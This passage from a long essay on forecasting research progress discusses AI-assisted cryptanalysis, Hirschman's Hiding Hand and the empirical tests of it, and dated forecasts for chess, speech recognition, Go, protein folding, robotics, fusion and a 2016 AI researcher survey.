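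Another route failed. In June 2026 four cryptographers had proposed a much faster attack, which relied on assumptions they had not yet tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending about two days trying to implement it with AI models and finding that one of the assumptions was false. This did not delay the other attackers, whereas a false assumption in a plan can delay everything that depends on it.

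As with factoring, these attempts should not all be counted as independent. Saarinen points out that HAWK's own designers knew most of the ingredients of the successful attack. Ducas thought that the attack built on ideas other researchers were already exploring, and that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction. The AI may therefore have brought the result forward by less than the two years of unsuccessful review suggest.

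Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and that nobody had taken that step earlier because too few people have studied problems of this kind. The funding assumption applies here too. The step was possible, but there wasn't enough expert time to explore it until AI greatly reduced how much such work needs.

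Believing that a route is hopeless can have the same effect as not funding it. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find and stopped. After a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new, it found an attack on one weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But AES is also an example of a very low hazard rate, since the full cipher became a standard in 2001 and the new attack doesn't break it.

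HAWK is weaker evidence about forecasts than RSA-129, because its reviewers were not predicting when someone would break it. NIST had also encouraged further analysis of HAWK's security assumptions, so a weakness was a recognized risk, even if this specific attack was not.

Whether the attack was a shortcut or an obstacle depends on the goal. It was a shortcut for anyone trying to break HAWK, but an obstacle for the designers, who wanted HAWK to become a standard, because a signature scheme is secure only if every attack on it fails. NIST wanted new signature standards but not necessarily this one, and it still had eight other candidates.

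### Goals that depend on one route

An obvious objection is that people on many projects are more like the designers than the attackers. In engineering and product work, the goal is often to finish one particular plan. Once a city has laid the foundations of a bridge, a better design invented elsewhere won't help it finish that bridge. If a competitor releases a new phone before a company can release its own, customers get one sooner, but the company's launch is no closer.

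This is a good objection, and it may help explain why the reader in the 2023 exchange had met mostly blockers. By the time anyone writes a construction schedule, the people in charge have already chosen the route. The city might have considered a tunnel or a ferry first, but nobody measures the bridge's delay against those.

Research is less tied to one route when the goal is a result that can be reached by any method. Examples include finding a faster algorithm, finding a material with a certain property, and settling a mathematical conjecture, as recent AI proofs have done. It helps if other people can check the answer without trusting the method. Pomerance notes that when a factoring method produces a factor, anyone can verify it by division, even if nobody has proved that the method works in general.

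When checking is slow, every route has to include that slow step. Claude found its AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Checking takes much longer in medicine, where many drugs might cure a disease but each needs clinical trials. Suppose the last five of the 20 years in the five-route example are a trial that any treatment must go through. Unlisted routes can then shorten only the first 15 years, and the expected arrival time is 12.8 years instead of 8.6.

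## Whether ingenuity offsets hidden difficulty in large projects

Even on a project with only one route, engineers can find clever ways around problems. The economist Albert Hirschman thought planners overlook this. In the 1960s he studied eleven projects that the World Bank had financed on four continents. He concluded that hidden difficulties can do less harm than expected, because people also underestimate how well they will cope with them.

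### The paper mill and the Hiding Hand

*The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill opened in 1953 to make pulp from the bamboo forests upstream. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. Botanists knew that flowering kills bamboo, but nobody knew that the dead stems would fall apart on the way down the river, or that the new shoots would take years to reach a usable size.

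The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, cut other kinds of timber nearby, and began testing faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than it started with. Its planners had overestimated the bamboo and overlooked the substitutes, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

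Hirschman suspected this was more than luck. People can't count on a good idea before they have it, so they underestimate their own creativity and would refuse many feasible projects if they knew how hard the work would be. If they underestimate the difficulties by about as much, they go ahead anyway. He called this the "Hiding Hand", a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

Suppose a project will cost $150 million and bring benefits of $180 million, but only because the staff will find a way around an unexpected problem. A planner who foresees neither the problem nor the solution might expect to spend $100 million for benefits of $120 million, and would approve the project. A planner who foresees only the problem would expect to spend $150 million for the same $120 million, and would reject a worthwhile project despite knowing more than the first planner.

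Hirschman also thought the timing of trouble matters, because people try hardest to save a project after they have put a lot of money and reputation into it. They may solve a problem late on that would have made them give up at the start. He compared two colonial schemes in East Africa that began at the same time and soon met similar financial difficulties. Administrators abandoned the groundnut scheme after a few years, and nothing remained of it. The other scheme, the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, was already built when the industrial boom it was meant to supply failed to come, so its managers built power lines to find new customers, first in Kenya.

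He admitted that the station's survival did not prove it had been a good investment. He also warned that people who have to be tricked into taking risks will start more projects that fail than people who can judge the risks properly.

### A test on 2,062 projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, asked how often ingenuity does offset hidden difficulties in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). They described an "evil twin" of Hirschman's idea, in which planners underestimate costs and also overestimate benefits. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016) gives a fuller account of the same data.

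Flyvbjerg and his colleagues spent twenty years collecting data on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual construction cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. To measure benefits, they divided actual use, normally in the first year, by the forecast. Use meant, for example, traffic on a road or electricity from a power plant. A cost ratio of 1.40 means a project cost 40% more than estimated, and a use ratio of 0.66 means it got 34% less use than forecast.

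| Project type | Average cost ratio | Average use ratio | Projects whose use ratio was higher than their cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 21% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
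| All | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

Use ratios were lower than cost ratios for all eight project types, and no type reached its forecast use on average. If ingenuity usually made up for hidden costs, the use ratios should be higher. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein compared the two sets of ratios with a Mann-Whitney test, which compares values by rank. If use ratios tended to be higher than cost ratios, a result like this would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 samples.

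The last column covers only 327 of the 2,062 projects, because most had a figure for cost or use but not both. The use ratio was higher than the cost ratio in 22% of the 327 and no higher in the other 78%. Flyvbjerg rounds the 78% to 80%, and in a later article he attributes it to all 2,062 projects, although classifying a project requires both figures. The split across the 327 projects is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but the split among the 16 bridges could easily be.

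Flyvbjerg also checked whether a few great successes made up for many disappointments. He found that the net losses in the larger group outweighed the net gains in the smaller one. He then tested Hirschman's idea that planners learn from such experiences, which he took to mean that overruns should shrink over time. Cost overruns showed no clear trend across 1,271 projects with known opening years, though they fell by about 0.5% a year among the 327 projects.

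However, the 22% is not quite the share of projects that ingenuity rescued, because the rule only compares two ratios, whether or not anything went wrong. A road that cost 20% less than planned and carried 10% less traffic than planned would count in Hirschman's favour, though it needed no rescue. A road expected to bring $3 of benefit for every dollar spent would count against him if it cost 50% more than planned and carried 20% more traffic, even though it would still return $2.40 for every dollar.

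### Hirschman's eleven cases

Flyvbjerg also argued that Hirschman's evidence was too weak to support a "general principle of action". Hirschman studied only eleven projects, and he admitted privately that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes". According to his biographer Jeremy Adelman, who read the field notes, the managers Hirschman interviewed repeatedly said that their projects had failed. Someone who looks mainly for troubled projects that recovered will find many examples of ingenuity, even if ingenuity rarely works.

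The paper mill's managers found a good answer to the bamboo problem, but solving the raw material problem was not enough to keep the mill successful. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, notes that one of Hirschman's defenders called the mill "a disastrous development failure", and that several of the other supposed successes failed soon after the study ended.

These criticisms are fair, but Hirschman's claim was more modest than the one Flyvbjerg tested. In the book, Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because the tasks look easier than they are, and Flyvbjerg reads this as a claim about more than half of projects. But "typically" describes how people come to start a task, not how often they succeed. In the magazine version, Hirschman wrote that people who get stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed". Flyvbjerg says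 that the magazine version left out the book's caveats, but that version has a whole section on the dangers of the Hiding Hand. A success rate of 22% is compatible with "sometimes", though it is too low to justify relying on the Hiding Hand when deciding what to build, which is how Flyvbjerg thinks many project promoters have used the idea.

### Replies and rival tests

Lepenies (2018) objected to the test, arguing that a statistical analysis of many cases is the wrong way to judge qualitative work like Hirschman's. Sunstein had said something similar before helping to write the test. His *Foreword* (2014) to a new edition of Hirschman's book describes Hirschman's approach as telling stories about surprising social mechanisms, without framing testable hypotheses.

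This defence protects the idea but makes it less useful. If the Hiding Hand is only something that can happen, no dataset could refute it, but a planner also has no reason to expect it next time. To use it in a forecast, a planner has to know roughly how often it works.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accepted that the idea could be tested but called Flyvbjerg's version a straw man. He found it ironic to refute Hirschman with cost-benefit analysis, the method the Hiding Hand was meant to challenge. He also objected that the test ignored costs and benefits over a project's full life, unintended side effects, and how managers solved problems.

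Ika, a professor of project management, then ran his own test on 161 World Bank projects. He asked the Bank's project supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate it on a seven-point scale. He separated how well the managers had run the project from how well the finished project served its purpose. He counted a badly run project with a good result as a case of the Hiding Hand, and one that failed on both measures as a case of the planning fallacy. About 21 projects (13%) fitted the Hiding Hand and about 5 (3%) fitted the planning fallacy. The other 84% fitted neither description, so neither was typical in this sample.

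Flyvbjerg objected that people tend to remember results as better than they were, and that supervisors have an interest in their projects looking successful. This is a serious problem, since the people giving the ratings had been responsible for the work. He also pointed out that Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would produce more successes than failures. But this effect is small. If the same division applied to both ratings, random answers would put 24% of projects in the Hiding Hand group and 18% in the planning-fallacy group, far from a ratio of four to one.

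Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) presented a stronger challenge in *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, a study of 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. They valued each dam's electricity over a 40-year life at what it would have cost to generate the same amount from fossil fuels. On average the dams cost 52% more than estimated, but their benefits were 89% higher than estimated.

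Of the 43 dams, 23 went more than 10% over budget. Fourteen of those were still worth more than they cost, for a combined gain of $11.3 billion, while the other nine lost a total of $2.3 billion. The economists separately cite a dam in Bhutan that met unexpected geological problems and cost 159% more than planned, yet its benefits still exceeded its costs.

| Test | Projects | Measure of success | Hiding Hand | Opposite |
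|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 infrastructure projects | Use compared with forecast, normally in the first year | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 World Bank projects of various types | Supervisors' ratings from memory | 13% | 3% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | 43 World Bank dams | Estimated net value over a 40-year life | 33% | 21% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein put every project into one of two groups. The other two tests leave out projects that went smoothly, so their percentages don't add up to 100. They also check whether a troubled project turned out well, while Flyvbjerg and Sunstein check whether it beat its forecast by enough to cover the extra cost. As with the second road, a project can turn out well and still fall short of its forecast.

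Definitions can't explain everything, though. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also compared average cost and benefit ratios as Flyvbjerg had, and the benefits were still higher, though the evidence was only weakly significant. This may be partly because they counted decades of benefits. Flyvbjerg, however, maintains that a bad first year usually predicts bad later years. For example, more than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year.

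The choice of projects may matter as well. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins point out that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most organisations do, so its dams may have been better to begin with. Not all of the extra benefit is evidence of ingenuity either, because a dam that replaces fossil fuels becomes more valuable when those fuels become more expensive, even if its managers have done nothing clever.

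On unintended side effects, Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects by the economist Roger Vickerman, which found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20%. Adding 20% to the average use ratio in Flyvbjerg's data would raise it from 0.90 to 1.08, still well below the average cost ratio of 1.39. But Hirschman had other kinds of benefit in mind. The San Lorenzo irrigation project in Peru became a model for dividing land into small family farms, and it trained administrators who could do the same elsewhere. Measuring how much water the farms used would not capture these benefits.

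### Applying the results to research

None of these tests measured whether projects finished early. The Hiding Hand is about projects that cost more than expected and may also be worth more, and such projects can still run years late. San Lorenzo was seriously delayed, and so was a project to improve pastures in Uruguay, which is probably the closest of Hirschman's cases to research. Adding legumes to the natural grassland proved unexpectedly complex, and scientists had to work out how to do it through research and field trials. They eventually did, and Hirschman considered the programme particularly successful, but its unexpected problems were still obstacles.

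Cost overruns aren't a clean measure of unknown unknowns either, because some planners know that their estimates are too low. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein list power as one cause of bad forecasts, alongside ignorance and psychology. Backers competing for money, like contractors bidding for work, have a reason to make a project look better than it is. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that "we always knew the initial estimate was way under the real cost" of a new transit terminal, which had gone about $300 million over budget. An overrun that the mayor's office expected isn't evidence of hidden difficulties. Researchers who apply for grants may have a similar reason to promise quick results, but someone forecasting when others will solve an open problem usually doesn't.

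Flyvbjerg measures infrastructure projects from the decision to build. Planners have already chosen the route by then, which also leaves little room for ingenuity. Other sources of pulp could keep the paper mill running but couldn't remove the need for it.

Regulation is a useful comparison because a rule often sets a result and lets each company decide how to achieve it. Companies sometimes invent cheaper ways to comply than anyone foresaw. According to Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, helpful and harmful surprises are about equally common in American regulation, and studies have found no systematic bias in the forecasts of costs and benefits. This fits the view that surprises are more balanced when people can choose their method. However, the samples are small, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein instead attribute the balance to competent analysts who are fairly well protected from political pressure.

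All three samples also leave out most abandoned projects. A railway that never opened has no first-year passengers to count, and Ika's supervisors chose projects that were complete or nearly so. Hirschman picked projects that had operated for several years, which ruled out any that failed as quickly as the groundnut scheme. This may not matter much for infrastructure, which is hard to abandon halfway. Even for IT projects, which are among the easiest to stop, Flyvbjerg cites an abandonment rate of only 9%. It matters more in research, since researchers abandoned more than a fifth of the surgical trials.

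If Hirschman was right about timing, ingenuity should also rescue fewer projects in research than in dam-building. A mathematician whose approach fails in the first week can drop it, having lost only a week. This avoids a lot of waste, but it also means some solvable problems don't get the effort that a half-built dam would. The AI model that attacked AES also stopped early, until a researcher told it to keep looking.

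Hirschman's main argument was that planners who knew all the difficulties would refuse projects that would have succeeded. None of these datasets can test this, because they also leave out projects that nobody started and can't show how those projects would have turned out. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins think the danger is real, and warn that planners will reject many worthwhile projects if they raise their cost estimates to match past overruns but ignore how benefits have varied. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about forecasters who only move their dates later.

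## AI and science problems that general methods solved, and ones that resisted

AI researchers have often given up on one approach to a problem and solved it with another, whereas a city can't switch to a better bridge design once it has laid the foundations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the methods that work best in the end are general ones that can use more and more computing power.

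Researchers usually plan as if the available computing power will stay the same. If it did, the main way to improve a system would be to add human knowledge, such as the rules of thumb that chess masters use. This helps for a few years, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Sutton names two techniques that can use the extra computation: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program to fit data or experience. Systems built around human knowledge tend to stop improving, partly because their added complexity makes the extra computation harder to use.

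A *general method* is one built for a wide class of problems that also solves a problem people once thought needed its own theory. If Sutton is right, general methods are a common source of shortcuts. A forecaster who lists the theories a field lacks and guesses when each will arrive may be counting on theories the field doesn't need.

However, Sutton picked the examples (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) after knowing how they turned out, and left out problems on which people used more computation without making progress. General methods also contain human ideas. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems still use convolution, which applies the same filter across a whole image, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks soon replied that this design is human knowledge too. The lesson also doesn't predict when general methods will win, and they took about twenty years longer in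 Go than in chess.

### Chess

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a talk Simon gave in November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline.

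This looks like a case of hidden obstacles. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) takes roughly that view, suggesting that a field's leading experts may be so excited by its advances that they understate its difficulties. But Simon and Newell also expected a different route. They thought they had the beginnings of a theory of how people solve problems without a reliable procedure, and that computers could imitate it. Deep Blue instead relied on special hardware that searched about 200 million positions a second.

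That route depended heavily on hardware. If computing power doubled roughly every two years, it grew about 33,000-fold between 1967 and 1997, so a comparable machine in 1967 would have searched about 6,000 positions a second. The method that eventually worked probably couldn't have met the deadline, however clever the programmers were. Simon and Newell could hardly have allowed for this, since Gordon Moore didn't publish the observation behind Moore's law until 1965.

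Experts also underestimated progress in AI. In 1996, after Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans, but it took only one. McDermott admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) and attributed the progress in chess to many small improvements. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave a similar account in *AI as Sport* (1997), describing the win as the end of a 22-year engineering effort.

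Deep Blue was therefore a shortcut only in a limited sense. It let IBM skip the theory of human thought that Simon and Newell had been counting on, but it came far later than they had expected that theory to succeed. According to Sutton, researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess were dismayed and objected that brute-force search was neither a general strategy nor how people play. McDermott thought the second objection confused, because the unconscious work of a grandmaster's brain would look just as "blind" if anyone could see it. But Deep Blue was certainly narrow, since it couldn't recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss a game it had played.

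In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That description is easier to accept for his prediction that a computer would become chess champion than for the date he gave, since it took forty years instead of ten. The talk also included the much larger claim that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in a "visible future". Open Philanthropy (2016) points out that Simon gave no explicit timeline for this claim, so its accuracy can't be scored.

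### Speech recognition

In a 1969 letter, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, wrote that no machine could type whatever people said without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He called most people working on speech recognition "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who did most to prove Pierce wrong, Liberman says the letter had a devastating effect. Most American companies and universities left the field or retreated to very small problems, such as recognising single words spoken by one known person.

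Jelinek's group at IBM kept working on general dictation. They used recordings and text to estimate how likely different sounds and words were, and had the computer choose the most probable sentence, instead of writing down rules of language. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that IBM's senior managers decided the group needed help from linguists and temporarily transferred three to it. Statistical methods of this kind, mainly hidden Markov models, nevertheless beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Neural networks later beat hidden Markov models while using even less human knowledge.

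People disagree about what deserves the credit. Sutton emphasises computation, while Liberman emphasises a very large number of small improvements to algorithms, which added up over several decades "without any major breakthroughs". Researchers could tell which small changes helped because they all tested their systems on the same recordings and used the same scoring method. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, credits the rapid gains of the 2010s to both faster graphics processors and better learning algorithms.

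I think Pierce was partly right, because good speech recognisers do contain a great deal of knowledge about language. But he was wrong that scientists had to understand that knowledge before engineers could build a machine that used it. The machine could learn much of it from examples.

Speech is unusual in having a long series of dated forecasts. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys in which people attending a speech recognition workshop predicted when a computer would be as accurate as an average human transcriber.

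| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the experts moved the date fifteen years later. For clear recordings of one person, the original date was probably the most accurate of the five. OpenAI's Whisper system, released in 2022, came very close to professional transcribers on that kind of speech. If its release counts as the milestone, the 1997 forecast was about two years too early and the 2009 forecast thirteen years too late.

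The respondents could hardly have foreseen the method that closed the gap. In 2003, 41% of them said that most systems would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, and the median predicted date for abandoning them was 2040. In 2021, nobody said never, and the median was 2025. Pessimism about products was more justified. Respondents in 1997 expected booking flights by voice over the telephone to be normal by 2007, but those in 2021 didn't expect it until 2030.

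Whether speech recognition counts as solved depends on the recordings. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the error rate of the best systems at about 4.4% of words across a range of tests, compared with 20 to 30% in 2005. The leading system gets about 2% of words wrong on speech read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. Meetings are much harder. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), seven systems got 30 to 39% of the words wrong in clean audio and 36 to 50% in noisy audio, mostly by leaving words out. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) still describes conversation among several people as a central open problem in speech processing.

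Even when a problem resists general methods, there may be another way to reach the practical goal. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared systems that transcribe office meetings. Some had error rates above 50%, counting words credited to the wrong speaker as errors, while the best had about 11%. Yet a language model produced roughly equally good summaries from their transcripts. Someone who needs minutes of a meeting may therefore not have to wait for transcription to become accurate.

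### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, Go seemed a better test of human thought. It has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and it's hard to tell who is ahead mid-game. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take another ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

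Many programmers had assumed that a strong Go program would need an expert's knowledge of shapes and territory. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that identified promising moves and predicted the likely winner. The networks first learned from human games and then improved by playing against copies of themselves. The human games turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A closely related program then learned chess as well, so the method was general, unlike Deep Blue's.

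Learning Go from as few games as a human plays is a different problem from beating the best players. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers considered a program that could beat the best players after training on only about 50,000 games. AlphaGo Zero used almost a hundred times as many. Strong programs also turned out to have strange weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top program with a strategy that another computer had discovered. A good human player would probably have noticed what he was doing.

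### Winograd schemas and protein structure

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun whose meaning changes when one word changes. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed these puzzles in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. His strongest claim was that a machine that answered a series of them correctly would almost certainly be thinking as people do. Many researchers expected the puzzles to require a large store of everyday knowledge and a way to reason with it.

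At a competition in 2016 the best program scored 58%, not much better than guessing. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% by taking a language model that had learned from ordinary text and training it further on thousands of similar puzzles. They gave it no theory of how objects like trophies and suitcases behave. The same model scored only 79% on a new set of puzzles that they had filtered to remove giveaway word associations, while people scored 94%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which two of Levesque's collaborators later helped write, concluded that passing the test had not required the common sense it was meant to measure. Levesque had been wrong about what the test would prove.

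A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. The obvious approach was to calculate the forces between the atoms and find the arrangement with the lowest energy. From 1994 a competition called CASP tested predictions every two years against structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. In its hardest category, the best median accuracy score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, about 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold produced the last two results.

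The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said in 2020 that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". His remark is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, because people may remember being more pessimistic than they were.

AlphaFold also fits Sutton's lesson less neatly than Go does. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century, and its designers built in knowledge of molecular geometry and of how related proteins evolve. They didn't need a complete physical theory of folding, but they still relied on biology. Knowing a protein's final shape also doesn't explain how it folds into that shape, and many proteins change shape as they work or have no fixed shape.

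### How the dates compare

Three of the five problems have forecasts definite enough to compare with the result. For speech, the table uses clear recordings of one speaker.

| Problem | Forecast | Expected | Arrived | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Chess | McDermott, 1996 | after "many years" | 1997 | too late |
| Speech | Workshop survey, 1997 | 2020 | about 2022 | 2 years too early |
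| Speech | Workshop survey, 2009 | 2035 | about 2022 | 13 years too late |
| Go | Hut, 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | at least 81 years too late |
| Go | Coulom, 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | about 8 years too late |

Four of the six dates were too late, but this doesn't show that experts are usually too pessimistic. People enjoy repeating forecasts that proved wrong. A forecast made shortly before a success also can't be too early by much. McDermott's could have been at most a year too early, but it could have been any number of years too late.

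The speech surveys are better evidence because the workshop repeated them regardless of the answers. After seeing twelve years of disappointing progress, respondents moved their predicted date much later, which made their forecast less accurate. Kokotajlo complained about this mistake, but a single problem can't show how common it is.

### Household robots and fusion power

Robotics has progressed more slowly. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could fold towels it had never seen before, but took about 25 minutes per towel.

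In 1997, McDermott guessed that the computing power behind Deep Blue would also drive sensors, wheels and grippers, so that computers might seem alive, like a strange kind of animal, before they seemed intelligent. Instead, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots before more than a few had a robot that could tidy a room.

General methods have reached robotics too. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from several kinds of robot, and it could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them. In October 2025 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. 1X said a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it didn't yet know. Such machines are much closer to being useful than the towel folder, but the 1X robot hasn't yet replaced human labor because it sometimes needs a person to control it.

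AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days because a lost game took little time and damaged nothing. A robot learning to wash dishes can practice only as fast as it can handle real dishes, and it breaks some of them. Language models could start from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but there was no comparable record of how hands move. Simulation helps robots learn, but cloth, water and clutter are hard to simulate accurately.

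With fusion power, each attempt is even more expensive. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* repeats the later joke that fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, was originally due to begin operating in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed starting research operations in 2034 and using full fusion fuel in 2039.

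Some of this delay came from funding choices. A US government plan of 1976 projected a demonstration reactor by 1990 with the most generous budget, by 2005 with a moderate one, and never with the lowest. Congress then provided less than the moderate amount. We therefore can't infer much about hidden physical obstacles from the plan's failure, because nobody tried the version that was supposed to work by 1990.

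Other delays did come from physics. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, had hoped that by 2012 they would produce more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. They did so in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant would still need to produce far more energy for each unit it used.

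Fusion has had at least one possible shortcut. Newer superconducting tapes can carry large currents in much stronger magnetic fields than older materials could, and a stronger field allows a smaller reactor. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a large magnet made from such tape in 2021 and is building a reactor that uses these magnets, though every other part of the reactor also has to work. By 2025 the company expected to demonstrate net energy gain in 2027, two years later than it had first hoped.

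This suggests an answer to the LessWrong reader who asked why some fields meet more blockers than others. In all five solved problems, researchers could test ideas cheaply against a fixed measure, such as a game result, a list of pronouns or a set of unpublished protein structures, so they could try many methods and drop most of them. A fusion team may get one serious test in ten years, and the whole machine must work for the test to succeed. Household robots are in between, since each trial costs less than a fusion test but is slow and messy. But anyone can find such a pattern in seven cases whose outcomes they already know, so a list of forecasts written before the results came in is more useful.

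### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers how many years it would be until each of 32 narrow tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the median answers. It judged that 10 of the tasks had been publicly achieved, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9 by then.

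Rethink Priorities also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the task had happened and 0 if it hadn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
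| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Multiplying the experts' forecast dates by 1.5 made the score worse, and so did moving them earlier. If research tasks generally took longer than experts thought, the later dates should have improved the score. The planning fallacy may not appear here because these experts were forecasting a whole field's progress rather than their own projects.

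The forecasts were about right on the overall pace but not on individual tasks. Eight tasks had a median date within the 5.5 years that Rethink Priorities used, and exactly half of them had happened. The four that had not were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Six other tasks with median dates ten years away happened early, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Rethink Priorities concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

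Those six early arrivals account for about 70% of the total squared error, and the worst surprises in this sample were shortcuts. Part of that 70%, though, comes from a rounding rule that treated any forecast between 10% and 50% as 10%.

A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it sounds. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have scored 0.21 too, though they would have had to guess the right overall rate. Rethink Priorities shuffled the experts' dates among the tasks and got 0.31, which suggests the experts knew something about which tasks were easier. But that was only one random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts' advantage was probably smaller than that comparison implies.

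### Disputes about the judging

Many of the verdicts were uncertain, and Rethink Priorities gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of completed tasks. After readers objected, it reclassified StarCraft as not done and explaining a game's moves as done. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten strong StarCraft players, but not clearly the best, and it didn't play from a video of the screen as the survey required. These two changes raised the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. A few more changes like these could close the gap in score between the actual forecasts and the shifted ones.

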